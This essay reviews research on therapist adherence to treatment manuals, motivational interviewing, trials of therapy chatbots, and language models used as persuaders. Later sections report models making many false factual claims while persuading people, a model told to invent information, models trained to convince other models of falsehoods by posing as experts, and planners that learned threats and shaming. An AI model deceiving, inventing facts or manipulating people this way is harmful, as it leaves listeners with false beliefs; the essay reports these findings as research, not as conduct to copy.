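In this research, *adherence* means how far therapists used the methods that the therapy prescribes, and *competence* means how skilfully they used them. Coders rate recorded sessions, and researchers correlate the ratings with how much the patients improved. If half of all patients improved and half had a therapist with high adherence, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that 53% of the patients with high-adherence therapists improved, compared with 47% of the others.

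Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, reviewed 36 studies and found correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither statistically significant. They suggest that adherence and competence may play little role in whether symptoms change, but warn that results varied a lot between studies.

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated this work with 62 studies. It added a third measure, *integrity*, which is meant to combine adherence, competence and a clear separation from other kinds of therapy. It also separately analysed the studies that allowed for differences between therapists.

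| What coders rated | Allowed for differences between therapists? | Samples | Patients | Correlation with outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | No | 37 | 2,015 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Adherence | Yes | 8 | 653 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
| Competence | No | 32 | 4,082 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Competence | Yes | 7 | 517 | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| Integrity | No | 4 | 538 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
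| Integrity | Yes | 3 | 405 | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.43 |

Some therapists get better results than others, perhaps because of their interpersonal skills. If coders also rate those therapists as more competent, competence will seem to matter more than it does. This could explain why the correlation between competence and results was lower in studies that controlled for differences between therapists, although only seven samples came from such studies.

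Integrity was the only measure with a significant correlation in both kinds of study. But this finding is based on seven samples in total, and researchers defined integrity inconsistently. Some used the term for a combined score of adherence and competence, without checking whether the treatment was distinct from other therapies.

A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes (0.23²). Power and colleagues compare this with 7.7% for the alliance between patient and therapist. The 7.7% figure comes from Fluckiger (2018), who combined studies published between 1978 and 2017. Questionnaires measure the alliance with items such as whether the patient believes the therapist is genuinely concerned about them.

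Research on other groups and therapies has found similar results for adherence. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a significant correlation of 0.096 between adherence and outcome in therapy for children and adolescents, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports that adherence made no detectable difference to how humanistic therapy compared with other therapies.

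### Why these correlations could be too low

Most therapists in these studies followed the manual fairly well. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for young people with anxiety, a score of 3.0 was the minimum for adequate adherence, and the lowest average for any therapist was 3.83. Clinical trials often train and supervise therapists to keep adherence high, so they include few who ignore the manual.

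This *restricted range* lowers the correlation. Let *r* be the correlation among all therapists, and *u* the spread of adherence scores in the trial divided by the spread among all therapists. If the relationship is a straight line, the trial will find a correlation of about:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation between adherence and outcome is normally 0.30, it drops to 0.16 in a trial where adherence scores have half the usual spread. Coding errors lower it further, to about 0.12 (0.16 × √0.6) if 60% of the variation in adherence scores reflects real differences.

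Language models vary much more in how closely they follow a strategy than therapists in a typical trial do. In Madani and colleagues' experiment, measured adherence ranged from 14.4% to 94.0%, depending on the model, prompt and training. A study of therapists who all roughly follow the manual can't show what happens to the clients of a model that doesn't follow its instructions in most replies.

The patient can also affect how closely the therapist follows the manual. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* points out that ratings based on real sessions may partly reflect the patient. Suppose that 100 patients with milder problems would improve by 10 points each if their therapists didn't follow the manual closely, 100 with harder problems would improve by 4, and following it closely adds 2 points for everyone. If therapists follow it closely with 20 of the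 milder cases and 80 of the harder ones, those patients improve by an average of 7.2 points and the other patients by 8.8. Following the manual would seem to do harm even though it helps. The bias could go the other way if difficult patients make the manual harder to follow.

A third possibility is that therapists do best when they follow the manual most of the time but depart from it when it doesn't fit. Power and colleagues cite a study of drug counselling in which medium adherence may have produced better outcomes than low or high adherence. A correlation can miss this pattern because it measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. Competence may also matter mainly at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* describes a study of CBT by Branson and colleagues that found no straight-line relationship between competence and outcome, although the most competent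 10% of therapists had the best results and the least competent 10% the worst.

Averages across therapies may hide real effects too. Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between competence and outcome in anxiety treatment, but a negative correlation in addiction treatment. These results concern competence, so they don't show that following the manual more closely would help.

### From the counsellor's words to the client's

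Motivational interviewing (MI) is based on a more specific prediction that clients will talk more about changing if the counsellor uses its techniques, and that clients who talk this way will go on to change. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018) tested both parts of this prediction in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, using 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom were trying to reduce a risky behaviour such as drinking.

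When counsellors used motivational interviewing (MI) techniques more often, their clients argued more both for change (*r* = 0.55) and against it (*r* = 0.40). Magill and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier review and suggested that it occurs because MI explores both sides of a client's mixed feelings. Session length could also contribute, since longer sessions allow more time for both MI techniques and client arguments on either side.

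Proportions avoid this problem. When a larger share of the counsellor's behaviour was consistent with MI, a larger share of the client's talk favoured change (*r* = 0.11), and clients with a larger share of such talk showed less of the risky behaviour at follow-up (*r* = −0.16). If MI worked only through this route, the correlation between the counsellor's technique and the reduction in risky behaviour would be about 0.11 × 0.16, or 0.02, the same as Webb and colleagues' figure for adherence. This calculation is rough because the two correlations may come from different sets of studies and MI could also help in other ways.

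How much clients argued for change (change talk) did not predict outcomes, but clients who argued more against change had worse outcomes (*r* = 0.19). Clients also argued more against change when counsellors did more things that go against motivational interviewing, such as confronting them (*r* = 0.16). This gives developers some reason to care whether a model avoids confrontation, as well as whether it reflects what the client says. But a counsellor may become more confrontational because the client is already arguing against change.

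The content of a counsellor's reflections also affects how the patient responds. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed the sequence of statements in 66 sessions with people with schizophrenia. Reflections about taking medication usually led to change talk, while reflections about not taking it mainly led to sustain talk. After a question about not taking medication, the patient argued against taking it 58% of the time and in favour 8%. Affirmations and statements emphasising the patient's control, which both count as good motivational interviewing, led to a neutral reply about nine times out of ten.

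A model told only to reflect could therefore do so in every turn and still spend the session drawing out reasons not to change.

Motivational interviewing (MI) as a whole seems to help somewhat more than the alternatives. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* cites a meta-analysis of 119 studies in which MI outperformed other interventions by 0.22 standard deviations. That figure covers everything a counsellor does in MI, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single technique.

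### What a trial of a therapy chatbot can show

Controlled trials have also reported that people's symptoms improved after they used generative therapy systems. *Move by Move* cites two such trials, by Heinz and colleagues (2024) and Rollwage and colleagues (2026), and notes that such results don't show how the models conducted the therapy.

If a chatbot instructed to use CBT reduces depression more than a waiting list does, the CBT techniques may be responsible, but people might also have improved because they had something to talk to every evening, because they expected to improve, or because the model was reassuring. The model might not have used much CBT. A trial that measures only symptoms can show that the system helped, but not whether the CBT was the reason.

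To test the strategy, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of the same chatbot, one with the strategy in its instructions and one without. They would measure symptoms and also have coders label a sample of each version's replies. Such a trial would need many more people than a comparison with no treatment. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

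*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

A trial with 25 people per group is large enough to detect a chatbot's advantage of 0.8 standard deviations over a waiting list. Differences between strategies can be much smaller. Motivational interviewing's advantage over other interventions is 0.22 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 324 people per group.

Poor adherence would make the difference even harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot uses the strategy in 80% of its replies with the instruction and 30% without it. If the benefit is proportional to use, the difference shrinks by half, from 0.22 to 0.11, and each group needs about 1,300 people. Unless researchers measured how often each version used the strategy, they couldn't tell whether a finding of no difference meant that the strategy didn't help or that the two versions had behaved much the same.

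Evidence that a model uses therapeutic moves as often as clinicians do also doesn't show that it helps the person. *Move by Move* states that its comparison doesn't measure outcomes or define good practice.

### Persuading people with facts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, directly compares persuasion strategies. Its three studies had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. The studies used 19 language models, which discussed 707 political issues with participants and tried to move them towards assigned positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

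For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random:

- *Information* asked for many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence.
- *Deep canvassing* asked the model to draw out the person's views before arguing.
- *Storytelling* asked for personal experiences and compelling narratives.
- *Norms* asked the model to show that other people agree.
- *Moral reframing* asked it to connect the position to the person's own values.
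- *Debate* combined techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.
- *Mega* described all of these and let the model use any or none.
- The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Models that could choose from the whole list were therefore less persuasive than models told to use facts. This suggests that models are poor at choosing the most persuasive strategy, or that a long list of options makes them use each one less effectively.

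Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models carried out the strategies, which few persuasion studies do. The number of factual claims is further evidence that the information prompt changed the models' behaviour. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

Many of those claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.84). The table shows the share of claims that scored above 50.

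| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

With the information prompt, GPT-4o gave people roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate with the other prompts. The information prompt asked for high-quality facts, so a false statistic misleads the listener and arguably also violates the instruction. A judge that looked only for factual-sounding claims would count it as a success.

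The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1-405B to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. Across the whole experiment, inaccurate claims didn't detectably increase persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. A developer might therefore be able to remove false claims without losing much persuasion, although checking 25 claims in every conversation would take work.

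These results may not apply to human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that storytelling and deep canvassing in particular could work less well when a model uses them, for example if people see AI as less empathetic.

The experiment also measured success from the persuader's point of view. Participants moved towards the position the researchers had assigned, whether or not it was a good one. Someone who changed their mind after hearing ten accurate facts might be better informed, and someone who did so after hearing ten false claims is probably worse off, but the experiment would count both as equal successes. In a follow-up to the first study a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

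### Persuading models of falsehoods

Results from experiments in which language models play the listener are even harder to apply to people. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, gave four models eleven psychological strategies, including flattery, repetition, appeals to authority, scarcity and using a large number of arguments. The persuader tried to convince a listener of a false claim, such as that the writer Eugen Roth, who worked in Munich, had worked in Paris. In the comparison of strategies, each model played both persuader and listener.

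Naming a strategy in the prompt often helped. For example, an appeal to scarcity raised Llama 3.1-8B's success rate by 15% compared with a prompt that named no strategy. But in most cases no single strategy was best across all four subject areas. GPT-4o accepted the false claim about Roth from a supposed scholar of European culture, but not when the persuader gave many arguments. Many arguments worked better than authority for the claim that a British art society's official language is Thai.

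This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that one strategy worked best, but the two experiments differ greatly in who is being persuaded. A person discussing housing policy can weigh new evidence against their values. A model that already has the right answer has no good reason to change it, so a strategy that changes its answer exploits some weakness in the model. The variation between subjects may therefore reflect the listening models' weaknesses more than which strategy suits which topic.

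Persuading someone by imitating an expert is a clear case in which success is bad for the listener. A persuader that did this perfectly would have followed its strategy, and may well have chosen the best one available, but the listener would end up with a false belief.

Ju and colleagues then used the results to train three models to choose strategies, with training that favoured messages that had worked over ones that had failed. The trained models used a wider range of strategies, whereas the planners Huang and colleagues studied usually relied on fewer. Different falsehoods required different strategies, so there was less to gain from always using the same one. Because variety helped the models deceive the listener here, it isn't in itself a sign of good support.

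### How strict should the strategy be?

One argument for strict adherence is that it lets other people check what a system does. If a clinic specifies that its chatbot should reflect what clients say and never advise without permission, a reviewer can read a sample of conversations and count the violations. Without such rules, the reviewer has to judge whether each reply was appropriate, and others may disagree. Power and colleagues support routine monitoring of human therapists for a similar reason, though they want services to check skill as well as adherence.

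Strict rules can also exclude harmful but effective moves, such as the threats and shaming that Huang and colleagues' planners learned to use.

The evidence that moderate adherence sometimes works best for human therapists is a weak reason to let models depart from their instructions. A good therapist usually sets the manual aside because of something they have noticed about the patient, while a model may just be returning to a habit, such as offering advice or reassurance. Either departure would lower an adherence score, whether or not it responded to the patient's needs.

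The argument against following a strategy strictly is that people's needs change in ways a developer can't fully predict. The client who has stopped taking insulin needs more than a reflection. In Zhang and colleagues' wildfire experiment, Ross needed a vehicle more than better arguments for evacuating. Even MI allows advice when the client asks for it, so a model that refused to give any would be stricter than MI requires.

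A developer could apply rules against threats, invented facts and shaming in every turn, but make the main strategy a default with stated exceptions, such as "Reflect, unless the client asks for information or mentions an immediate danger." A coder could then check both what the model did and whether an exception applied.

However, this makes the instruction conditional, and a model can detect that a condition holds without acting on it. For the most serious exceptions, it would be safer to have a separate system check for signs of danger and pass the conversation to a person if it finds any.

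The developer could also have the model record which exception it is using each time it departs from the default. Coders would need to check these records, but researchers could then compare how people fared after justified departures and after lapses. A single adherence score doesn't distinguish between the two.
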